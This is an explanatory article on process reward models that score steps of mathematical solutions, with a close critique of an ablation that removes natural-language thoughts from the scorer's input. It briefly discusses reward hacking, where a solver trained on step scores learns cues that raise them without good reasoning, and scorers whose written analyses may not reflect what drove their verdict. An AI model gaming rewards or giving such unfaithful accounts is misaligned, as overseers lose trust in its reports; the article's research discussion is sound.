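# What Process Reward Models Respond to in Mathematical Reasoning Steps

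## How a process reward model scores a solution

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, usually to a mathematical problem. The solution comes from a solver, a separate language model that writes out its working before stating an answer. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution a single score and is trained on whether the final answer is right. Solvers make mistakes, so researchers build both kinds of reward model to discard bad solutions or to train the solver to produce fewer of them. Process supervision means using feedback on the steps, and not only on the final answer, to select solutions or train the solver.

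Outcome reward models came before process reward models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a "verifier" to predict the mark. They also noted that this marking counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) measured how often this happens with the trace error rate, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step.

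Scoring each step seems the obvious remedy, provided that the score responds to the reasoning in the step. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier paired with a large solver did much better than a large verifier paired with a small solver, and they suspected that the verifier was often "relying on relatively coarse heuristics".

### From steps to scores

A baker makes 5 trays of 12 rolls, sells 42 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does she fill? A solver might answer this problem in three steps. The thought is the words that state what to do next, and the math part is the equations that carry it out.

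| Step | Thought | Math part | PRM score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find how many rolls the baker makes. | 5 × 12 = 60 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Take away the rolls she sells. | 60 − 42 = 18 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Divide what is left into bags of six. | 18 ÷ 6 = 3 | 0.85 |

No real model produced these scores; they only serve the arithmetic below. Write $x$ for the problem and $s_1, \dots, s_t$ for the steps so far. The score of step $t$ is then, in the notation of Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*,

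$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_1, \dots, s_t)\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is a neural network with trainable parameters $\theta$ and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. The 0.80 for step 2 therefore depends on the problem, step 1 and step 2. Step 3 does not enter into it. An outcome reward model has the same form, except that it takes in the finished solution and returns a single number.

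Developers make a PRM by training an existing language model to score each step of a solution. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team at Alibaba (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaced the layer that predicts the next word with two small layers that return one number at the last token of each step. (A token is the unit of text a language model works with, a short word or a piece of one.) In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) kept the usual output and trained the model to predict a label as if it were the next word. With either method, the model can score every step in one pass over the solution.

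Training pushes each score towards a label $y_t$, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, by minimising

$$-y_t \log r_t - (1 - y_t)\log(1 - r_t).$$

If step 2 has the label 1, a score of 0.80 gives a loss of 0.22 and a score of 0.35 gives a loss of 1.05. This formula doesn't favour any aspect of the text. Words, digits, line breaks and the number of steps so far all reach the network as tokens, and training keeps whatever combination of them predicts the labels, so experiments are needed to find out what a trained PRM responds to.

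Comparing whole solutions also requires a rule for turning step scores into a solution score. Suppose a second attempt at the baker's problem makes an error in step 2, writing 60 − 42 = 24, and so ends with 24 ÷ 6 = 4. Its steps have the invented scores 0.97, 0.35 and 0.93.

| Solution score | Correct solution (answer 3) | Flawed solution (answer 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.75 |
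| Last | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Product | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The flawed solution scores higher than the correct one if only the last step counts, because that step contains no new mistake (24 ÷ 6 is 4). The mean can also favor a flawed solution if it has enough padding. For example, nine steps at 0.97 and one at 0.35 average 0.91, which is higher than the correct solution's score. The product has a slight bias against long solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.60 while three multiply to 0.86. Lightman and colleagues acknowledged this bias but used the product because it can represent the probability that every step is correct. Using their PRM to choose among 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems gave a correct answer 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

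The argument for using the minimum step score is that one bad step spoils a solution, which Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare to the weakest link in a chain in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. Not all papers use the minimum, however. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) got its best results from the last step's score and acknowledged that this amounts to using the PRM like an outcome reward model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also chose the last score, which did marginally better than the product of the step scores. Two papers that report that a PRM selects good solutions may therefore be measuring different things, and a good result with the last score is weak evidence about the scores of the earlier steps.

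### Where the labels come from

People supply the most direct labels. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had labellers judge each step of solutions to problems from MATH, a collection much harder than GSM8K. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. Labellers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, and in nearly all of the data collection they stopped at the first negative step. The team mostly chose solutions that its best PRM so far had rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have misjudged a step in each one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

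Human labelling is expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically. A language model starts from the baker's problem and step 1 and finishes the solution eight times. The rollout label of step 1 is the fraction of those completions that reach the known answer, 3. If six of the eight do, the label is 6/8 = 0.75. A cruder version, the hard label, is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does, so step 1 would get a 1. No person or program examines the content of the step to produce either label. Wang and colleagues labelled roughly 440,000 solutions this way, with eight completions per step, and trained their PRM on the hard labels.

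The last common source of step labels is another model, which checks each step in writing and returns a verdict. Zhang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judge 860,000 solutions that already had rollout labels, and kept only those where the judge and the rollout labels placed the error at the same step. About 40% remained, which is a low rate of agreement for two methods meant to label the same property.

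A step label can record whether the step is correct or whether it tends to lead to the right answer. Zhang and colleagues want to reserve the name PRM for models that predict the first and call models that predict the second value models. The two labels can differ for a false step such as 60 − 42 = 24, because a capable completer may notice the error and redo the subtraction. If it does so and reaches the right answer in two of eight runs, the step gets a rollout label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1. Conversely, a correct opening step on a hard problem gets 0 if the completer never manages to finish the solution. Wang and colleagues explicitly defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead treats a step label as a judgment of whether the step is correct, not whether the solver is on the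 right path.

For a step to be correct, its conclusion must be true and must follow from the earlier steps. Jia and colleagues call a step erroneous if it fails either requirement. If a solver wrote "so she fills 3 bags" straight after step 1, the statement would be true, but nothing before it would support it. The second requirement is called logical coherence, and a PRM could be good at spotting false statements but poor at judging coherence. Each source of labels biases the score in a different way. In PRM800K, which humans labeled, a step must also make progress to get a positive label, although Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive at test time, which removes most of the difference.

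The equations in the baker's solution are ordinary notation, and a solver can make mistakes in them as easily as in words. A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, and software accepts or rejects every inference in it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly lists proof checkers with compilers and unit tests as symbolic verifiers, and lists outcome and process reward models as learned ones. Experiments that compare "formal" or "mathematical" language with natural language in PRM inputs compare notation with words and do not involve a proof checker.

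In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used Lean to label proof steps for training a PRM. They had a language model write each step twice, once as a sentence and once in Lean, then ran the Lean version. They labeled the sentences correct up to the first Lean failure, and labeled the failing step and every later step incorrect. This produced 152,005 step labels without human annotators. The PRM trained on these labels takes only the sentences as input.

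Labels from an exact checker were still noisy, because a Lean step can fail through clumsy code even when the mathematics is sound. Another model audited a sample of failed steps. In the four classes of failure that concern the formal code, it rated 77% to 93% of the steps mathematically sound, and the researchers discarded those classes. In each of the two largest classes they kept, the same model still rated 13 of 30 failed steps sound.

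### What people do with step scores

The simplest use of a solution score is best-of-N, which samples N solutions to a problem and keeps the one with the highest score. This is also the usual way to evaluate a PRM, but it is a lenient test because the PRM only has to rank solutions, which it can do without locating any errors. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they increased N to 400 and then began to fall, which they attributed to the growing chance of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

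Guided search uses the PRM's scores while the solution is being written. In the greedy version, the solver proposes several candidates for each step, the PRM scores them, and the best one is added to the solution. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, use the scores after the solution is complete. They find the lowest-scoring step, keep everything before it and have the solver rewrite the rest. In the flawed baker solution, the solver would keep 5 × 12 = 60 and continue from there. Unlike best-of-N, this method needs scores that correctly locate the error.

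Step scores can also serve as rewards in training the solver. Wang and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter solver a reward at the end of every step, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%. It reached 81.8% when an outcome reward model replaced the PRM. Training is the most demanding use of step scores because it changes the solver in whatever direction raises them. If something unrelated to good reasoning raises the score, the solver can learn to produce it, which is called reward hacking.

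When a problem has a known answer, a strong alternative now is to compare the solver's answer with the known one and reward a match. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe such automatic checks as the most direct way to get feedback at scale and warn that the scores of learned reward models remain proxies. A trustworthy step score would be most useful for proofs, because a proof has no final answer to compare and its correctness lies entirely in the steps.

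### PRMs that write before they score

Early PRMs returned only a number. Many newer ones, called generative PRMs, first write an analysis of the step and then give a verdict that depends on the problem, the steps and the analysis. For the flawed baker solution, such a model might write that 60 − 42 is 18, not 24, and then output "incorrect". *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that a generative PRM can beat conventional PRMs with 1% of the labels in PRM800K. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also gives the scorer the later steps and its own earlier verdicts. The formula above does not describe such a model, because the score of step 2 depends on step 3.

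Process reward models have quickly become better at finding errors. ProcessBench tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution, or recognize that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them, so a model that approves every solution scores zero. A 7-billion-parameter scalar PRM trained on PRM800K scores 56.5. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, report 85.2 for a 4-billion-parameter generative model. They trained it on 3,200 solutions without step labels, rewarding it only for predicting whether each solution as a whole was right.

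General-purpose models can score steps when given only instructions. *PRISM* (2026) prompts a model to write a note of at most twelve words on each step and then a mark of +1, 0 or −1. In tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.7 on ProcessBench without special training. On their own, harder benchmark of 200 proofs, four commercial models labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs, and in one set of runs all four made errors on the same 26 proofs.

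A written analysis gives a human reader something to inspect. It does not settle what moved the verdict, since the network could have arrived at the verdict from some cue in the solution and written a plausible analysis on the way. Fan and colleagues have a result that makes the worry exact. Let $Z$ be the written analysis, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ whether the solution is right, and $R$ the model's internal representation of the solution before it writes anything. Then

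$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is the information that the analysis adds about which steps are correct. On the right, the first term is how uncertain the outcome is before the model writes its analysis. The second grows with the model's error rate $P_e$ as long as $P_e$ is below one half, and the third is how uncertain the outcome would remain if all the step labels were known. If a superficial feature, such as the length of a solution, already predicts the outcome, the first term is close to zero and the inequality guarantees nothing. The model can then predict outcomes correctly while its analysis carries no information about the steps. Fan and colleagues list such shortcuts first among the conditions under which their method should work less well.

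### Needed, used, or checked

Discussions of what PRMs respond to often conflate three questions: whether some part of the input, such as the thoughts, is needed for good scores; whether a particular PRM uses that part; and whether using it amounts to checking the reasoning.

A retraining ablation addresses the first. The experimenter removes the thoughts from all the training solutions, trains a new PRM on what is left and compares it with one trained on the full text. *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* (2024) uses this design. It trains one reward model on full steps, another on equations alone and a third on only the newest equations, then has each guide the same solver through a greedy search with five candidates per step. When scoring step 2 of the baker's problem, the second model would receive 5 × 12 = 60 and 60 − 42 = 18, and the third would receive only 60 − 42 = 18.

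If the reduced model does as well as the full one, the missing part was not needed for that level of performance, but the full model may still use it. "Take away the rolls she sells" and "60 − 42" overlap in content, so a model trained on both may use either.

Finding out what a given PRM uses requires test-time perturbation, which means changing the input while leaving the PRM as it is. One can reword the thought in step 2 and keep the equation, or change 18 to 24 and keep the words, and then check whether the score changes. A change suggests that the PRM uses what was edited, but edited text can look unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in the score may reflect that oddness more than the loss of information. If the score doesn't change, the PRM is insensitive to that edit but may still respond to others.

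Neither design answers the last question by itself. Suppose the score of step 2 falls when 18 becomes 24. The network may have done the subtraction, or it may have detected that "24" is unusual after "60 − 42 =", which takes no subtraction. Telling these apart requires steps whose correctness doesn't match the cue, such as a fluent step that is wrong or a clumsy one that is right.

Lightman and colleagues published a few cases of this kind along with their PRM. In one, Alice and Bob each have a bag holding one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents they began with. The solver counts five ways to exchange the same colour, but there are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice moved and can return either. The PRM gave the sentence with this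 error a high score. The sentence reads well, and the arithmetic after it is correct. In another solution, the PRM did not flag a strange justification but did flag the false factorisation in the next step. Two hand-picked examples cannot show how often this happens, but in both the PRM missed faulty reasoning that contained no miscalculation.

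## Removing the words from solution steps

In the baker's solution, the thought "Take away the rolls she sells" comes before the equation 60 − 42 = 18. In *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, Yiran Ma, Zui Chen and colleagues trained one PRM with such thoughts and another without them, and the two guided a solver about equally well.

In *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought* (2024), the cognitive scientists Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argued that human reasoning does not require language. Ma and colleagues applied this idea to language models, proposing that a PRM could learn to judge mathematics from equations alone, much as a skilled mathematician can check an expression without talking it through.

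### One model plans and another calculates

Ordinary solutions mix words and equations within a sentence, so the two can't be separated cleanly. Ma and colleagues separated them by dividing the work between two copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta. One copy, the guide, writes the thought, and the other, the student, carries it out. The guide's instructions forbid calculations, and the student's instructions require an equation in every step. On GSM8K, the student must also end each reply with "The answer is" and a number, even if the number is only an intermediate result. The guide signals the last step by opening its thought with "Now you can answer the problem in this step."

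Write $T_k$ for the thought in step $k$ and $E_k$ for the student's reply, which is the math part. The solution so far is then the state

$$s_i = (T_k, E_k)_{k=0}^{i}.$$

Ma and colleagues treat solving a problem as a Markov decision process, the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions that move it between states and collects rewards. The action is the next thought $T_{i+1}$, and the student's reply $E_{i+1}$ completes the next state. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of a state is the probability of finishing correctly from there. A rollout label estimates the same probability.

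### Collecting preferences with tree search

To get states of known value, Ma and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the game-playing program AlphaZero. The root of the tree is the problem and every other node is a state. The search starts at the root and moves down the tree, going at each node to the child with the highest value of

$$\frac{c(s_{i+1})}{N(s_{i+1})} + w_{\exp}\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s_i)}{N(s_{i+1})}}.$$

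Here $N$ is the number of times the search has visited a node, and $c$ is the number of those visits that led to a correct answer. The first term is the node's success rate so far. The second term is large for nodes with few visits, and the weight $w_{\exp}$, which Ma and colleagues set to 1, controls that term's influence.

Suppose the search has passed 100 times through the state in which the baker has 60 rolls. The thought "Take away the rolls she sells" has had 40 visits and 30 successes, which gives 0.75 + 0.34 = 1.09. Another thought, "Work out how many bags all the rolls would fill", has had five visits and two successes, which gives 0.40 + 0.96 = 1.36. The search tries the second thought next, because five visits are too few to write it off. (The plan does work: 60 rolls fill ten bags, the rolls she sells would have filled seven, and three remain.)

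When the search reaches a node without children, the guide proposes six thoughts and the student carries out each one, which adds six nodes. The two models then continue from one of these nodes until they reach an answer or the depth limit of eight. The result updates the counts of every node on the path back to the root. Ma and colleagues ran 500 of these iterations on each problem. Since solvers write the same answer in many formats, they used a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-Math-7B to check whether answers were correct, both during the search and in the later tests.

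They then compared the values of nodes within each tree and kept a pair only if the values differed by more than 0.7. The better state in every pair thus succeeds more than 70% of the time and the worse one less than 30%. For example, if "Take away the rolls she sells" has a value of 0.95, the plan with the bags 0.60, and the mistaken thought "Add the rolls she sells" 0.05, only the first and last form a pair. The threshold removes noisy comparisons, but it also removes most choices between two workable plans. A written explanation might help a PRM most with those choices, so the training data may have favored equations from the start.

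Training then pushes the score of the better state above the score of the worse one. Ma and colleagues call this contrastive learning and do not print their loss. The usual loss for such pairs is

$$-\log \sigma\big(V(s^{+}) - V(s^{-})\big),$$

where $V(s^{+})$ and $V(s^{-})$ are the scores of the better and worse states. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.20, and so do scores of 12.0 and 10.5. A PRM trained this way ranks candidates for the same problem, and its scores have no fixed level that marks a step as correct.

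### The four inputs

Ma and colleagues trained four kinds of PRM on the same preferences and varied only the input. The table gives their names for the models and shows what each would receive when scoring step 2 of the baker's solution.

| Model | Input for step 2 | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Full-Context | Thoughts and math parts of steps 1 and 2 | $V_1\big((T_k, E_k)_{k=0}^{i}\big)$ |
| Math-Only | Math parts of steps 1 and 2 | $V_2\big((E_k)_{k=0}^{i}\big)$ |
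| Single-Step Math-Only | Math part of step 2 | $V_3(E_i)$ |
| Next-Thought | Thought and math part of step 1, thought of step 2 | $Q\big((T_k, E_k)_{k=0}^{i}, T_{i+1}\big)$ |

Comparing Full-Context with Math-Only tests whether the words in the solution steps matter. The Next-Thought model instead scores a plan before the student has carried it out.

Ma and colleagues do not state whether the Math-Only model still receives the problem. Their notation suggests that it does, because the root state $s_0$ is the problem itself and the Math-Only input starts at $k = 0$. But they also describe the input as "only the math expressions", which would exclude a story about a baker. There seems to be no public code that would show which reading is correct.

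The two readings lead to quite different findings. If the problem stays in the input, the Math-Only model still has the most useful words, which explain what 42 stands for and what the question is. The experiment then shows that the solver's commentary adds little to the problem and the equations. If the problem is missing, nothing in the input indicates that the baker sold 42 rolls, and the model has to rank the candidates by how much their equations resemble those of successful solutions. That result would be more surprising, though not absurd. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the question from the input of trained reward models generally changed their scores less than deleting solution steps did.

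### Accuracy with and without the thoughts

In the main test, each PRM steered a greedy search in which the guide proposed five thoughts per step and the student carried out each one. The baseline is the accuracy of the same Llama solver writing a single solution without a PRM. Ma and colleagues built their PRMs on two base models: DeepSeek-Math-7B, which its developers had trained further on mathematics, and the general-purpose Qwen2-7B.

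| PRM base | Test set | No PRM | Full-Context | Math-Only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | 78.47 | 86.20 | 85.82 | −0.38 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH | 31.16 | 38.58 | 39.64 | +1.06 |
| Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | 78.47 | 82.94 | 83.78 | +0.84 |
| Qwen2-7B | MATH | 31.16 | 35.58 | 35.10 | −0.48 |

Removing the thoughts made accuracy slightly worse in two comparisons and slightly better in the other two. The GSM8K test set has about 1,300 problems, so the 0.38-point difference in the first row equals five problems. The base model mattered much more. With full input, the DeepSeek PRM scored about three points higher than the Qwen PRM on both test sets. Ma and colleagues also measured how often each model ranked a pair correctly during training, and the results were similar with and without the thoughts.

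Ma and colleagues repeated the search 20 times over each dataset and compared the two inputs with t-tests. The p-values were 0.86 and 0.89 on GSM8K and 0.44 and 0.45 on MATH. A p-value of 0.44 means that two equally good PRMs would show a gap at least this large 44% of the time. They concluded from these values that leaving out the words has a negligible effect.

A high p-value alone cannot establish that a difference is negligible, because noisy data or too few runs can also produce one. The right tool is an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within a margin chosen in advance as negligible, say one point.

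Ma and colleagues report no such interval, but it can be roughly estimated from their figures. Accuracy is around 85% on the 1,300 GSM8K problems, so the solver's random sampling gives the result of a single run a standard deviation of at most about one point. Averaging 20 runs cuts this to less than a quarter of a point. If the t-tests compared 20 runs of each PRM, the 95% interval for the difference on GSM8K lies within about 0.7 points of zero. The same calculation for MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, gives about 0.6. The near-equality is therefore probably real for these specific trained PRMs and test sets, and the evidence for it is stronger than it appears from the p-values.

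The t-statistics also cast doubt on the paper's remark that the Math-Only model can even outperform the Full-Context model on MATH. On MATH, the statistics are 0.79 for the Qwen PRMs and 0.77 for the DeepSeek PRMs; on GSM8K, they are −0.18 and −0.14. The two statistics for each test set have the same sign, but the corresponding differences in the table have opposite signs. If Ma and colleagues subtracted in the same order each time, two of the four differences in the table must have reversed in the repeated runs. The 1.06-point advantage may well be one of them.

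Repeated searches do not show how much results vary between training runs, however. Ma and colleagues seem to have trained one PRM for each combination of input and base model, and training again with a different random seed might produce a PRM that is a point or two better or worse. An unlucky training run could therefore have hidden a real benefit from the words. This is less likely to have happened in all four comparisons, so the table is hard to reconcile with a large and consistent benefit, but not with a benefit of about one point.

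Equal accuracy would also mean little if the test could not detect a missing input. It evidently can, since the Single-Step Math-Only model did worse than the Math-Only model in all four comparisons. Both PRMs may still owe part of their success to a cue unrelated to judging mathematics, which is harder to rule out. For example, the number of steps so far is available with or without the thoughts, and Ma and colleagues noticed that search with their PRMs tended towards shorter solutions.

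The same limit may also have held back the gains of both models. Giving the Math-Only model ten candidates per step instead of five raised accuracy only from 85.82% to 85.90% on GSM8K and from 39.64% to 40.06% on MATH. Keeping the three best partial solutions at each step instead of one brought accuracy to 88.17% on GSM8K and 40.24% on MATH. More candidates give a good scorer more to choose from, so the small improvement suggests that either the solver rarely produced better steps or the PRM failed to recognize them. Ma and colleagues did not run the Full-Context model with these larger searches, where any advantage from the words might have been easier to see.

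### A larger solver and a puzzling base model

Ma and colleagues next used the Math-Only PRM with the DeepSeek base to guide Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a solver almost nine times as large as the one that had produced the training preferences. Accuracy rose from 90.37% to 92.95% on GSM8K and from 48.48% to 54.12% on MATH. This cut the solver's errors by 27% on GSM8K and 11% on MATH, compared with 34% and 12% for the 8B solver, so most of the benefit carried over to the larger model.

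This is good evidence that a small PRM can help a much larger solver, in line with what Cobbe and colleagues found for outcome verifiers. Ma and colleagues also take it as a further sign that PRMs can concentrate on mathematical language alone. To support that, they would need to compare the Math-Only PRM with a Full-Context PRM guiding the same 70B solver, but they report only the Math-Only result. Removing the words could make a PRM easier to transfer, since two solvers probably differ more in their wording than in their equations. But a larger solver may also write clearer thoughts, which could help a PRM that receives them.

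When Ma and colleagues trained Math-Only PRMs on several base models, Llama-3-8B did worse than Qwen2-7B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llemma-7B, another model specialized in mathematics. They found this surprising because Llama-3-8B is good at mathematics. They tentatively suggest that models have trouble assessing themselves, since the solver was also a Llama-3-8B model. Another possibility is that Llama-3-8B depends more on the words than the other base models do. A Full-Context PRM built on Llama-3-8B would test that, but they compared base models only for Math-Only PRMs. Until this weakness is explained, it is risky to assume that results for DeepSeek-Math-7B and Qwen2-7B hold for language models in general.

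### Words can be redundant and still matter

Even if a PRM does not need the words, it may still use them when it receives them. Let $Y$ record which of two states is better, let $T$ be the thoughts and let $E$ be the math parts, together with the problem if the PRM receives it. Adding the thoughts to the equations can reduce the uncertainty about $Y$ by

$$I(Y; T \mid E) = H(Y \mid E) - H(Y \mid E, T).$$

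The equal accuracies suggest that this quantity is small, or at least that models of this size cannot use it. They do not limit $I(Y;T)$, the information that the thoughts would provide on their own. If the guide's thoughts had only repeated the contents of $E$, the first quantity would be zero, but a PRM could still rely entirely on the thoughts to score steps.

The design of the search makes this overlap especially large. The guide wrote its thoughts at a temperature of 0.7, where temperature controls how random a model's output is. The student replied at temperature zero, so it gave essentially the same reply whenever it received the same thought in the same state. All the variety among the five candidates therefore came from the thoughts. When the Math-Only PRM scores 60 − 42 = 18 higher than 60 + 42 = 102, it is in effect choosing "take away" over "add" based on what each led the student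 to write, even though it never receives the thoughts themselves.

Equal accuracy could also result from two effects that cancel out. The guide generated text at a temperature of 1.3 during the tree search, which makes wording erratic. A Full-Context PRM has to learn to ignore that variation, which may lower its accuracy about as much as the useful content of the thoughts raises it. If so, the words might improve accuracy with cleaner prose or more training data.

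Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, offer a measure that could show whether a Full-Context PRM uses the words. They define the influence of token $i$ as

$$\mathcal{I}_i = R(y) - R(y_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}),$$

where $R(y)$ is the PRM's score for the text and $R(y_{i \leftarrow \varnothing})$ is the score after a padding token, which carries almost no meaning, has taken the place of token $i$. If the baker's second step scores 0.80 and drops to 0.55 without its minus sign, the influence of the minus sign is 0.25. Computing this for every token would take one pass through the PRM per token. Wu and colleagues avoid the expense with a linear approximation,

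$$\mathcal{I}_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R^{\top}(e_i - e_{\varnothing}),$$

where $e_i$ and $e_\varnothing$ are the vectors that represent the token and the padding token inside the PRM. One forward and one backward pass then yield all the influences together.

Wu and colleagues built the method to distribute a step's reward over its tokens when training a solver, so they convert the absolute influences into shares that add up to 1 within each step. Adding up the shares of the tokens in the thought would show how much of a Full-Context PRM's sensitivity is to the words. Redundancy misleads this measure as well. If "take away" and the minus sign carry the same information, the PRM's score may stay the same when either one is removed, and both will seem unimportant. Detecting this would require removing them separately and then together.

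### The words that stayed in

"Math-Only" is also a slightly misleading name. The student is a chat model instructed to include an equation but not to avoid words. A natural reply to "Take away the rolls she sells" would be "She has 60 − 42 = 18 rolls left. The answer is 18." Ma and colleagues built each PRM's training set by selecting the corresponding components of the recorded steps, and they do not mention stripping words from the replies. If they used replies like this one whole, the Math-Only PRM's input still included the information that 18 is the number of rolls left. The ablation would then have removed the plan but kept a short verbal account of the result.

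Removing the thoughts does remove at least one piece of information, the guide's announcement of the last step. On GSM8K every reply ends with "The answer is" and a number, so without the announcement, a reply that gives 18 as an intermediate result can look exactly like one that wrongly gives 18 as the final answer. Only the Full-Context PRM receives the announcement, but the Math-Only PRM did about as well anyway, perhaps because the solver seldom stopped early.

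Ma and colleagues conclude that PRMs have "some intrinsic affinity for mathematical expression, not natural language". Their comparison of Full-Context and Math-Only shows that the equations suffice, which supports at most the first half of that claim. The thoughts alone might also suffice, in which case the two would be interchangeable, but the experiment has no PRM trained on the thoughts of completed steps without the math. The Next-Thought model is no substitute, because its input includes the earlier equations and it scores a thought before its result has been written.

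A PRM trained only on thoughts could not catch an error like 60 − 42 = 24 from the thought for that step, because the guide is not allowed to calculate. But later thoughts depend on earlier results, so a strange result may lead to a strange next instruction. How many errors a PRM could catch this way is an open question. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' PRM for proofs, which takes each step as a sentence without the Lean version, does at least show that a scorer can learn from sentences when they contain the mathematics.

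### The solver still needs its words

Ma and colleagues started from the idea that mathematical reasoning might not need natural language, but their experiment removes language only from the scorer's input. In both the tree search and the final test, the guide still writes a thought before every calculation, and the student calculates only in response to it. Even the Math-Only PRM starts from a language model trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text, and it may draw on that training when it scores a step like 60 − 42 = 18.

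There is some evidence that words matter a good deal to solvers. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) estimates how strongly individual tokens in the training examples affect a solver's reasoning. In the roughly 100 most influential mathematical examples, the top 5% of tokens were mostly verbal connectors such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore". In programming examples they were mostly code and syntax markers. This is compatible with the finding about scorers, because a solver may need "However" to turn back from a mistake, while a scorer that receives the corrected equation no longer needs the word.

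A scorer that isn't given the thoughts also can't detect errors in them. Suppose the guide writes "Add the rolls she sells" and the student, knowing the problem, replies 60 − 42 = 18 anyway. The explanation is wrong, but the equation is right. The Math-Only PRM must give this step the same score as the correct version because its input is identical. Ma and colleagues count only final answers, so this kind of mismatch would not lower the accuracy they report. It may not matter to someone who only wants the right answer, but it means the Math-Only PRM can't be used to supervise the explanation that a person will read.

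### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with newer or larger models, so the 2024 result rests on 7-billion-parameter PRMs and a solver that answers in short, tidy steps. Current solvers often write long passages that try an approach, express doubt about it and start again, and much of that text contains no equation. Removing the words from such a solution would take out far more than a one-line instruction.

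*Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) has the closest later design and also divides each step into a plan and its execution. Its 32-billion-parameter reward model takes as input the question, all earlier plans and executions, and the plan or execution being scored. Including the question removes the ambiguity about the problem statement. But the plans always remain in the input, so we cannot tell from the search's accuracy whether the reward model needed them.

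Two other papers address related questions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) includes a PRM trained only on data derived from PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. It did worse on mathematics, and on ProcessBench in particular, than PRMs trained on the natural-language solutions of PRM800K or Math-Shepherd. Formal training data evidently isn't enough for a PRM to score mathematics well, but the subject matter changed along with the notation, so the result does not isolate the effect of the words. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests newer PRMs, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, by altering the solutions they score rather than retraining them on solutions with parts removed.

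A new version of the experiment would also need harder material than GSM8K and MATH, where nearly every step amounts to a calculation. A step in a proof may consist of choosing a case, naming an object or explaining why an earlier result applies, so removing the words may leave no equation. The miscount that Lightman and colleagues' PRM missed in the two-bags problem was in a step like this, and a PRM given only the correct arithmetic that followed would have been even less likely to detect it.

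## Removing earlier steps and the problem statement

A solution can be wrong even if every equation in it is true. The baker makes 60 rolls and sells 42. If a solver then writes 60 ÷ 6 = 10, the division is correct, but the solver has packed rolls that were already sold. A PRM can catch this mistake only by comparing the step with the earlier steps or the problem, so removing those parts of the input is one way to test whether PRMs make that comparison.

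### Scoring the newest equation alone

The table compares two of the PRMs that Ma and colleagues trained. The Math-Only model receives all the equations so far, while its single-equation version receives only the newest. Gains are in percentage points over the solver without a PRM.

| PRM base | Test set | Gain, all equations | Gain, newest equation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | 7.35 | 3.64 | 50% |
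| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH | 8.48 | 6.30 | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | 5.31 | 3.18 | 60% |
| Qwen2-7B | MATH | 3.94 | 1.92 | 49% |

A PRM given only the current step still provides at least about half of the benefit. A single equation can reveal a miscalculation such as 60 − 42 = 24 or an implausible quantity such as 2.83 bags, so a good part of the apparent supervision of reasoning in this search may be filtering out individual bad lines.

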